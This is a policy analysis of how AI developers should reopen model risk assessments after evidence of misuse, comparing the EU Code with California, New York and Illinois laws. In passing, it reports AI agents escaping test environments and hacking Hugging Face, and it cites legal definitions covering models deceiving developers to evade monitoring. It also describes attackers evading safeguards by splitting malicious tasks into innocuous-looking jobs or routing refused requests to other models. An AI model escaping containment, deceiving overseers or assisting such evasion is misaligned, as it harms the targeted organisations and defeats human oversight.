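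Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, although only large developers face a penalty for failing to report. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Unlike the EU's incident report, it has no entry for the root cause. The developer may send an amended report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

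### Which misuse counts as an incident

The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), loss of control over a model, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. Misuse by customers will normally have to qualify under the last of these.

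A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

1. giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as extortion or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
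3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The invented extortion case doesn't meet the definition, for two reasons: its $1 million of harm is a thousandth of the threshold, and a person ran the crime. The condition about human supervision would exclude even a far larger attack if the attacker directed the model throughout. A crime might meet the definition if the criminal gave the model one instruction and left it to work alone for a week, but the law doesn't specify how much supervision is "meaningful". The law sets no such condition for weapons, so expert-level help that leads to enough casualties or damage counts even if a terrorist stays in charge.

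SB 53's definition of a reportable incident does not cover near misses, except that deception by a model can qualify without causing any harm. A developer that stopped a customer partway through making a biological weapon would have strong evidence about its threat model but no incident to report. The Legislature cited monitoring AI's effects after deployment through incident reports as one reason for the law, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the Code's wider duty of post-market monitoring.

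### Whether SB 53 requires a reassessment

Suppose a developer released a model in January, has not changed it since, and learns in May of the lone extortionist. No transparency report is due, because the model is neither new nor modified. The three-monthly summary doesn't cover customers' use of the model, and the crime is not a critical safety incident. The company might consider the case at its yearly review, but it doesn't have to revise its framework, and even if it does, it doesn't have to re-estimate the risk from any model.

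The result could be different if the developer had made a promise in its framework, because a large developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state Attorney General can seek this penalty. If the developer had promised to reassess a model within 30 days of evidence that contradicted a threat model, for example, ignoring such evidence would break the law. Anthropic's commitment to a Risk Report every three to six months would be enforceable in the same way if it were part of the framework the company publishes under SB 53.

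SB 53 only requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks, so a promise in it to update risk assessments with evidence of misuse might not extend to ordinary extortion. The developer can also delete the promise if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The prospect of penalties for breaking the promise also gives the developer a reason to write the framework vaguely.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers some reason to correct old claims when they release a new model. If a developer's transparency report for the new model repeats a claim that its own investigators have disproved, the developer could not easily rely on the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban is harder to apply to a report that was accurate when published and has merely stayed on the company's website.

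SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An analyst whose superiors ignored evidence of weapons misuse could take it to the Attorney General. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share them with its officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

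### New York's RAISE Act

New York replaced the original text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with one much closer to California's SB 53 before the law took effect. The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies from 1 January 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the New York law, unlike California's, covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, and it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

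The review duties are nearly identical to those in SB 53. A large developer must review its framework at least yearly, publish and justify material changes within 30 days, and publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten subjects, while SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's approach. The added detail may produce more specific update criteria, but these would still be for updating the framework.

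The quarterly summaries again cover internal use. They go to a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't put off the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. As in California, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. But New York uses California's definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline doesn't apply to misuse below the catastrophic level.

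New York also requires registration, and a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The act sets no filing date earlier than 1 January 2027. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information in the statement materially changes. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts, although the office can require more. As the statute stands, new evidence of misuse would not require the developer to renew the statement early.

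The office's power to make rules is more promising. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that help safety and transparency, and the act gives information after a critical safety incident as an example. The office could use this power to require a developer to report, for example 60 days after an incident, whether and how it had revised its risk assessment. It is less clear whether the office could require the revision itself, because this part of the power concerns reporting and publication. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have issued any rules.

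### Illinois and the independent audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call its annual independent audit a significant step beyond the other two laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. It repeats California's incident definition, yearly framework review and internal-use summaries. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. From 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement much like New York's and renew it every year.

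Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The developer's framework mostly determines whether an auditor would check that the risk assessment took evidence of misuse into account.

The audit tests compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. If the developer promised in its framework to reassess risks when investigators find evidence against a threat model, the auditor needs the case files to check whether it did. The act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. If the developer made no such promise, it can argue that abuse reports and usage logs are irrelevant to the audit and withhold them.

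An auditor could still ask for records of misuse investigations on other grounds. An auditor can't easily check whether a published statement about catastrophic risk is misleading without knowing what the company's investigators have found. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have the authority they need. A thorough auditor might pick twenty misuse cases from the past year and trace each from the investigator's file to the next risk assessment. The act neither requires nor forbids this test.

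The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in Section 15. Yet the act lets developers comply through a federal law only if, among other conditions, that law requires audits of both their catastrophic-risk assessments and their incident reporting.

The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" and may recommend improvements, but the act doesn't require an opinion on whether the risk estimates are right. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking, which would make it slower to trace individual cases. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney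 General.

### Enforcement and proposed amendments

As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public. California's emergency office has not yet produced its first annual incident report. The law requires these reports from 1 January 2027, and they will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

The attacks by AI agents that escaped from test environments showed how narrow SB 53's definition of an incident is. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to this hack and that Scott Wiener, the senator behind the law, called this a mistake.

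California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers to compliance with "California laws" without naming SB 53. The subpoena covers cybersecurity risks as well as incidents, so it could bring OpenAI's risk assessments to the state's attention even if SB 53 did not apply.

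OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This change would help with attacks that start during testing, but it would add no duty to monitor misuse by customers after release.

On 18 November, California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation. According to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026), they include "ongoing oversight requirements for developers". Such requirements could fill the gap for released models if they apply after release and cover risk assessments.

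### Federal preemption

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it, but no federal statute had done so by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal measures short of a statute. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The White House proposed a national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that federal regulation implicitly preempts conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to preempt state law.

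Congress can restrict state AI laws, and a House bill called the FRONTIER Act would do so. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Depending on how courts read "new", it might leave existing laws in place but prevent a state from adding a duty to reassess risk after misuse.

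On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would preempt only state laws less protective than the federal one. A state duty to reassess would probably survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the revision would also expand incident reporting, and that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. Trahan's party won majorities in both chambers in November.

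The length of any preemption is also in dispute. At a panel on 1 December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year clause in the proposed federal act, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### The state laws and the EU Code compared

The main difference between the Code and the state laws is that the Code requires the developer to revise the risk assessment of a particular model, while the states' yearly review covers only the framework.

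| | EU Code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined; a material change to the model; a fixed date | A fixed date; a new or substantially modified model; any criteria in the developer's framework | Same as California | Same as California |
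| How often | Model Report: every 6 months for the most capable models, with exemptions. Framework: every 12 months | Framework: at least yearly. Internal-use summary: every 3 months or on another reasonable schedule | Same as California, but the office must agree to another schedule | Framework and audit: yearly from 2028. Internal-use summary: every 3 months or on another agreed schedule |
| What the developer must revise | The risk assessment and the Model Report | The framework, as appropriate | The framework, as appropriate | The framework, as appropriate |
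| Who receives the results | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where necessary | The public (framework, transparency report); the Office of Emergency Services (internal-use summary) | The public; the office within the Department of Financial Services (internal-use summary) | The public; the emergency management agency (internal-use summary, audit report); the Attorney General (audit report) |
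| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Must the developer reassess an unchanged model because of misuse evidence? | Yes, if the evidence materially undermines the justification | Only if its framework requires it | Only if its framework requires it | Only if its framework requires it |

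## When new evidence should reopen a risk assessment

The EU Code and the state laws use three kinds of trigger for reassessing risk. A date trigger requires the developer to reassess after a fixed time. A model-change trigger requires reassessment when the developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or opens it to more users. An evidence trigger requires reassessment when the developer learns something new about the world, such as that one person can now carry out extortion alone. Only an evidence trigger responds directly to misuse, because criminals can change what they do while the model stays the same and the next scheduled reassessment is months away.

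Evidence triggers were also the rarest kind in developers' own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. On the criterion for test frequency, Anthropic got full marks for tying its tests to both elapsed time and computing power. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for testing every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. Ten scored 10% or less on updating their risk models with newly discovered risks, and ten scored that low on monitoring changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers. The scores measure companies' written commitments as of 2025, not their practice, and some companies have revised their frameworks since.

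### The argument for evidence triggers

The argument has five premises:

1. The verdict that a model's risk is acceptable depends on assumptions that the developer could not check before release.
2. Those assumptions can become false, or turn out to have been false all along, while the model stays the same.
3. They do not fail on a schedule.
4. Some failures leave traces that the developer can find before the next scheduled review.
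5. In some of those cases, leaving a wrong verdict in place costs more than reassessing.

If all five hold, a developer that finds evidence against an important assumption should sometimes reassess at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled date.

The extortion example illustrates the first two. The third is the main argument against relying on dates. With a review every six months, evidence that arrives at a random moment waits three months on average. Participants in the 2026 workshop on risk modelling could not agree on how often developers should update their risk models, but according to Jackson and colleagues, they generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt an update, "rather than … fixed calendar schedules alone". The participants feared that a purely calendar-based cycle would produce too few updates when things change quickly and waste effort when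 they don't. Their examples of triggers were a significantly more capable model, a novel attack campaign, the results of a new capability test, and the failure of a core assumption.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because how much evidence reaches the developer depends on the crime. Extortion has victims who complain, but someone who learns from a model how to grow a pathogen may leave only a few conversations that look like a student's homework. Triggers based on evidence of misuse therefore work best for frequent crimes and worst for the rare catastrophes that most frameworks focus on.

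Some critics of the Code wanted to drop fixed dates. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned comment in the German parliament's lobby register, calls a draft requirement for six-monthly reports on developers' frameworks "not risk-based" and argues that it would divert safety engineers to redundant paperwork. The comment proposes updates to Model Reports "as deemed necessary based on major shifts in a model's risk profile". Paperwork does take time, but under this proposal the developer would decide when an update was necessary, and a company that failed to notice a major shift would not have to update its report.

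In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs recommend reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, so that developers know what to expect, and making emergency updates in very rare cases. Combining regular reviews and emergency updates also makes sense for a risk assessment, although two years between reviews would be far too long.

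### Objections and replies

An evidence trigger leaves the developer to judge whether the evidence is material when it is already earning money from the released model. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how developers handle such discretion. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and compared each change with the company's published account of the revision. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict standard, and 30% on a lenient standard that gives credit for naming the general class of commitment. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict standard, companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

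Zhu's study is about frameworks, so it can't establish that developers also play down misuse evidence. His coding rule accounts for some of the weakening, because it counts a change that goes in both directions as a weakening. A language model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Even so, the pattern is a reason not to let the developer alone decide whether new evidence is material.

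Conditions written in advance remove part of that discretion, and the idea is older than the Code. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended that developers use their threat models to set thresholds for action. In one example, the threat is that an AI model makes biological weapons easier to design. The threshold is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a novel dangerous pathogen, or has used similar capabilities to design a harmless agent. If such evidence appears, the company calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to safety-critical users and moves everyone else back to an older model. Including the harmless agent is sensible because it lets the company act before anyone has made a weapon.

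These thresholds were meant to start an incident response, but the same observations could also reopen a risk assessment. *Deployment Corrections* also recommends a way for staff to trigger a response manually when the facts are alarming but meet no threshold. A list of conditions needs this exception because no one can foresee every kind of misuse.

Outside reviewers can check the developer's judgement. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the baseline risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models with independent information. They also warned against organisations selling services to a developer and later auditing it. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment in any of the twelve frameworks to let outside evaluators report without interference, so a developer's promise of outside review is worth little unless the developer also states who controls the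 findings.

A second objection is that a duty triggered by evidence rewards a company for not looking for it. A developer with three investigators will find fewer reasons to reassess than one with thirty. Developers may also fear that a written record of a new danger will be used against them in court. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who disclose risks in good faith, because people without such protection may have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

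A fixed review date is the best reply to this objection, provided the review includes a search for evidence. The developer should have to record where it looked and what it found, even if it found nothing. Measure 3.1 of the Code partly covers this by requiring signatories to gather information that does not depend on the model, for instance from incident databases, market analyses or expert interviews. But the signatory decides how deeply to search, in proportion to the risk.

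The opposite problem is too many alerts. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports of misuse in a year, and ten of them contradict something in its risk assessment. Its screening sends reviewers nine of those ten, but also 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Reviewers would then find no contradiction in roughly five out of six reports they read, and they may start to skim. A stricter screen would reduce this work but could also miss more of the ten. *Deployment Corrections* describes the same trade-off in security monitoring and recommends that analysts calibrate alerts with the people who know the application.

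The practical approach is to reassess in stages. An analyst spends an hour checking a report of misuse against the assumptions in the risk assessment, and passes it to the people who can reopen the assessment only if it contradicts one of them. This works only if someone has written the assumptions down.

### A register of assumptions

The register of assumptions that Jackson and colleagues describe becomes a set of triggers if each entry also names the observation that would overturn it. For the invented extortion example, three entries written before release might look like this:

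| Parameter and assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Observation that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attempts a year, because the crime takes a skilled team | Police records of earlier extortion cases, all by teams | Low | One person with no hacking background completes an extortion with the model, or investigators confirm more than five attempts in a year |
| 10% of attempts succeed | Red-team exercises and expert estimates | Medium | Six or more successes in 20 realistic trials |
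| $1 million of harm per success | Losses of mid-sized companies in earlier cases | Low | One confirmed loss above $10 million, or a shift towards hospitals and utilities |

The entries need different kinds of evidence. One sound case can overturn the first, but the second relies on trials because it needs a count of failures. If the true success rate were 10%, six or more successes in 20 independent trials would happen only about 1% of the time. A single large loss doesn't disprove an average of $1 million. But the developer expected only one success every five years (2 × 0.10 = 0.2 a year), so a reliable average would take decades, and it has to treat one very large loss as a warning.

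*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes an extortion campaign from early 2025 that Anthropic's investigators uncovered. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in one month and demanded up to $500,000. An analyst at the developer in the example would probably mark the first entry as overturned, because the case contradicts its assumptions about both attackers' skill and the number of attempts. The other two entries would stand for now, because nobody counted the targets that the criminal failed to break into, and a ransom demand doesn't show what a victim paid or lost in total. But the analyst should flag both for review, because they were also based on the assumption that the attackers were skilled teams.

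A register helps only with the assumptions it lists. *Toward Risk Thresholds* also describes an espionage campaign, discovered by November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group let AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work. Before then, a developer might never have recorded the assumption that a person has to direct each step of an attack, because it seemed too obvious to mention. Developers should therefore use scheduled reviews to look for missing assumptions as well as to check whether the listed ones still hold.

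### A rule for reopening the assessment

When an entry falls, the developer still has to decide whether a full reassessment is worth the effort. A simple rule is to reopen the assessment when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the verdict of "acceptable" is wrong, given the new evidence; L is the cost of leaving a wrong verdict in place until the next scheduled review; and C is the cost of reassessing now.

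Suppose that p is 5%, L is $10 million and C is $0.2 million. The expected cost of waiting is 0.05 × $10 million = $0.5 million, which is more than C, so the developer should reassess. The break-even value of p is C divided by L, or 2%. Losses could reach $10 million even in the extortion example if lone criminals made 500 attempts before the next review, 4% of them succeeded, and each success caused $500,000 of harm.

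The rule assumes that a reassessment would find the error and that the developer could then prevent the whole loss. If both would happen only 40% of the time, the expected benefit falls to $0.2 million and the two sides of the rule are equal. The date of the next review matters too. If the $10 million would build up evenly over ten months and the review is only one month away, L is $1 million and the expected cost of waiting is $50,000, so the developer can wait.

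C is the easiest input to estimate, since the company knows roughly what its staff, computing power and outside evaluators cost. A record of how often past verdicts were wrong would help in estimating p, but few developers have a long one, and some errors never come to light. The person who estimates p may also have written the original assessment. L depends on the number of attackers and the harm they do, both of which the new evidence has put in doubt.

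Deciding whose costs count is even harder. Victims bear most of the loss, L, while the developer pays the cost of reassessment, C. A company that expected to bear only a tenth of the loss would calculate 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000 and leave the assessment closed, even though reassessing would benefit society. A regulator could therefore reasonably require L to include harm to everyone.

The rule also gives little guidance about catastrophes. If L is $10 billion, the break-even chance of error is one in 50,000, and nobody can tell whether a verdict's chance of being wrong is above or below that. Almost any relevant finding would then justify a reassessment. For such risks, it is better to set the conditions for reassessment in advance and to spend the first few days on a cheap check of the assumption in question. For ordinary crime, the rule is useful mainly for ranking findings and for making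 the developer state its guesses so that others can dispute them.

### Hard cases

The Code's "materially undermined" test and the p × L rule often lead to the same decision, but not always.

Suppose a developer expected its model to play a part in 500 phishing frauds a year and finds evidence of about 250 in the first six months. Although each fraud has a victim, the developer had already accepted this level of risk. If anything, p should fall, say from 5% to 1%, which would reduce the expected cost of waiting in the worked example to $0.1 million, below the cost of reassessing. Under the Code's general test, the developer wouldn't need to reassess either, because the justification already allowed for these frauds. These conclusions hold only if 250 is close to the true number. If investigators notice half of all cases, there were about 500 in six months, twice the rate the developer expected.

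The two tests can give different results after a single incident beyond the assumed skill limit. Suppose the developer had set its limit at $5 million of expected harm a year, and adding lone criminals raises its estimate from $0.2 million to $1 million. The assumption about skilled teams is false, but the estimate is still below the limit and the verdict is probably still right, so p is low and the rule may not justify a full reassessment. The Code would still require an update if the justification relied on that assumption. Updating is better here, because the next model's assessment could otherwise repeat the false claim.

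The type of attack matters as well as the attacker's skill. *Toward Risk Thresholds* quotes Amazon's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks, which concerns a moderately skilled person who can use the model to find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. An amateur who breaks into 17 companies with stolen passwords would be far less skilled than that, but the case would not show that the model can find new vulnerabilities.

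When an attempt to cause catastrophic harm fails, the developer needs to know why. Suppose a user tries to get help with a dangerous pathogen and a filter blocks every request. This supports the assumption that the filter works, although it may also be evidence that attempts are more common than expected. If the filter let the answers through and the user failed only because the culture died, the safeguard failed and luck prevented the harm. The developer should then reopen the assessment under either test, since the Code lists near misses among the grounds for an update and L is enormous. A condition for reopening that requires a complete success would miss this case. Stelling and colleagues similarly criticise Meta's 2025 framework because its process for adding new risks starts only when a model can enable a threat scenario from end to end.

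When the incident involves a competitor's similar model, the developer usually has only a published report, without the logs. A report that unskilled people now attempt extortion is relevant to every developer that assumed otherwise, because criminals can switch models. A report of one trick for getting past the competitor's filter is less informative about a different filter, but the developer can try the trick on its own model in an afternoon. If the incident makes the developer only half as worried as one involving its own model would, p in the worked example is 2.5% and the expected cost of waiting is $0.25 million, which is still more than the $0.2 million cost of a reassessment. The Code's test also covers incidents with similar models, so it can require an update here too.

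## What misuse evidence shows and what it misses

Before a developer uses a finding to change an estimate, it should ask how the finding was obtained. A threat report, a list of banned accounts and a police file may describe the same crime, but each leaves out something different, and none is a random sample of misuse. A developer that treats its case files as a complete record will underestimate the number of attempts and may overestimate or underestimate the other parameters.

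### What each source records

Threat reports are the most detailed public source. In them, a company's investigators describe selected cases, including who the users were, what they asked the model to do and how the company responded. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. The company's September 2026 report explains how some cases were found. In one case, a filter for biological content blocked a grant application for research on enhancing the chikungunya virus. The follow-up uncovered a platform that gave dozens of scientists covert access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

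Most of the figures in Anthropic's report describe the size of a single operation. A network of fake dating apps ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A French-speaking "hacktivist" (a politically motivated hacker) tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist figures are unusually useful because they include targets the attacker may have failed to break into. They still don't give a general success rate, since Anthropic probably would not have reported a campaign that had no successful break-ins. Anthropic does not appear to state how many accounts it screened, how many operations it found in total or what share of misuse it thinks it catches.

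The February edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has seven named case studies: two scams, one case of "virtual targeting" and four covert influence operations. The June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) has ten. OpenAI chooses which cases to write up, so the drop from ten to seven is not evidence that misuse declined.

Google can find crimes that people commit with other companies' models because it has sources beyond the use of its own model, Gemini. The May edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for the victims. The September edition adds activity in cybercrime communities, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). Google's reports are strongest on methods. Hindustan Times' *Threat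 actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, which covers the November edition, describes AI agents that compare software before and after a security update, work out which weakness the update fixed and attack anyone who has not installed it. That is good evidence of how quickly an attack can follow an update, but it doesn't show how many criminals work this way.

Account enforcement data comes closer to a count. For a separate analysis of cyber misuse, Anthropic used 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 after automated safeguards or its investigators identified them. An analyst would need the number of active accounts over the same period to calculate a rate. Accounts also don't correspond reliably to people, so the 832 accounts could belong to far fewer than 832 people, or to more. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026) reports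 that one attempt to copy a Google model used more than 100 million prompts, spread over thousands of stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts. Anthropic, by contrast, found a single account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Governments and security companies usually start their investigations from the victim or the weapon. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have historically uncovered weapons programmes by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. This kind of evidence includes harm that no AI developer prevented, which the developers' own reports tend to lack. But investigators often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. Jackson and colleagues report that public portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution, even when other sources have confirmed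 it.

Incident databases, such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker, gather many events in one place. Participants in the 2026 workshop on risk modelling thought such historical data was useful for building a risk model and checking its predictions. But an entry often records only that an incident occurred, not which tools the attacker used or what the AI system did. Sources also disagree widely about the damage. If one source puts the loss from a break-in at $1 million and another at $10 million, a risk model's prediction of $3 million could look too high or too low.

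Developers can also analyse ordinary use. Software can summarise conversations, group similar ones and show analysts only the groups, so that nobody has to read an individual's messages. This helps developers estimate what share of all use is misuse, which they can't do from case reports alone. The method works better for detecting romance scams than attacks with pathogens, because one person planning an attack may never have enough similar conversations to form a group that analysts would see.

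Anthropic's September report includes one result that resembles a systematic count. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of states it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harmful use. The count includes harmless projects, so it gives some idea of how common the worrying ones were among the activity Anthropic could link to these institutions.

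### Why the record is biased

Undetected cases don't appear in any of these sources, so the estimated number of attempts is too low. Anthropic's report describes several ways of staying hidden. The hacktivist worked for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account, and mixed his traffic with the legitimate owners' traffic. The platform behind the chikungunya case used a "zero data retention" service, which hid the content of its users' requests. An Iranian group split the work on its malware into small jobs that looked like harmless web development. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently against the small jobs.

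Because some misuse goes undetected, it is also hard to interpret a finding of no misuse. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. The safeguards may have kept criminals away, or the criminals who got past them may also have been good at avoiding detection. Misclassification can instead inflate the count of misuse cases. Anthropic published five cases of research that could support biological weapons, but it does not assert that the scientists involved intended harm. A database that listed all five as attempted attacks would overstate the number of attackers.

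Careless criminals are easier to catch, so known cases make criminals as a whole look less skilled than they are. Anthropic says that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because more capable users can make each request look legitimate. One operator in its ShinyHunters cases left his own server's address and the access codes for several of his bots exposed. If most known cases involve people like him, a developer will underestimate the average chance of success and the average harm.

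A developer also cannot see what people do with somebody else's model. If that model is open-weight, anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, and the original developer has no logs to search and no account to ban. For example, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so banning his account did not shut it down. The operator of the chikungunya platform programmed it to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Such a request may appear in Anthropic's records as a successful refusal, or not at all, even though the user got an answer.

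This blind spot makes estimates of total AI misuse too low. But it makes a developer's estimate of its own model's uplift too high if the developer ignores what criminals could have done with a free model.

Developers also filter the evidence when they choose what to publish. Workshop participants were concerned that developers highlight successes and leave out failures. The February OpenAI report consists of cases in which the company banned accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). A reader who knows only such cases will think that detection and enforcement work better than they do. Anthropic does admit some failures, such as the operator of the chikungunya platform regaining access within days of being banned.

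Favoring striking cases inflates the estimated harm per case, but a successful ban can make harm look too small. Anthropic shut down a commercial influence operation with about 70 fake news sites and at least 8,913 articles before the operation had built a real audience. Using that result to estimate the reach of undetected networks would probably give too low a figure, since those networks are still publishing.

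It is also hard to separate what the AI model contributed from what the attacker could already do. Anthropic judges uplift by how AI changes the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Its investigators, who have no control group, compare the results with what they would have expected of people working without AI. In one Chinese espionage case, two of the operators were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company, so crediting Claude with everything they achieved would overstate its uplift.

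Uplift can also go unrecorded when AI use leaves no trace. Google's May report describes criminals who planned mass break-ins with a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google does not believe they used Gemini, but it has "high confidence" that they used some AI model, because the code contained many tutorial-style comments, an invented severity score and textbook formatting. If a criminal removed these signs before using the code, the attack would be recorded as ordinary crime.

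There are almost no cases of catastrophic misuse to count. If attacks occurred independently at an average of one a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. Three years without an attack are therefore weak evidence that the true rate is far below one a year, let alone one in a thousand years. Estimating the rate as zero because no attack has happened yet is too low, but after a single attack, a simple average would be too high. Anthropic's five biological cases provide evidence about earlier steps, such as who seeks access and how they get it. Anthropic does not take them as evidence that Claude has made a biological attack imminent.

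### When reported cases rise

The invented figures below show three ways in which a developer's detected cases could double from 50 to 100.

| | Active users | Misuse cases per million users | Actual cases | Share detected | Detected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| This year, if misuse becomes more common | 10 million | 40 | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| This year, if detection improves | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 50% | 100 |
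| This year, if the number of users grows | 20 million | 20 | 400 | 25% | 100 |

If the number of detected cases doubles, only better detection would explain the increase without a change in the actual number of cases. Even then, the developer may have to raise its estimate, because it now knows about cases it had missed. If the increase comes from a doubling of users, the rate per user stays the same but the number of victims doubles, so a developer that reports only the rate could overlook a real increase in risk.

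The number of active users is enough to show whether user growth explains the rise. To distinguish more misuse from better detection, the developer can keep last year's detector running unchanged beside the new one. If the old detector again finds about 50 cases, the rise probably comes from the new detector, and if it finds 100, misuse has probably increased. This comparison becomes less reliable over time as criminals learn to avoid the old detector. If the developer kept last year's conversations, it can also run the new detector on them.

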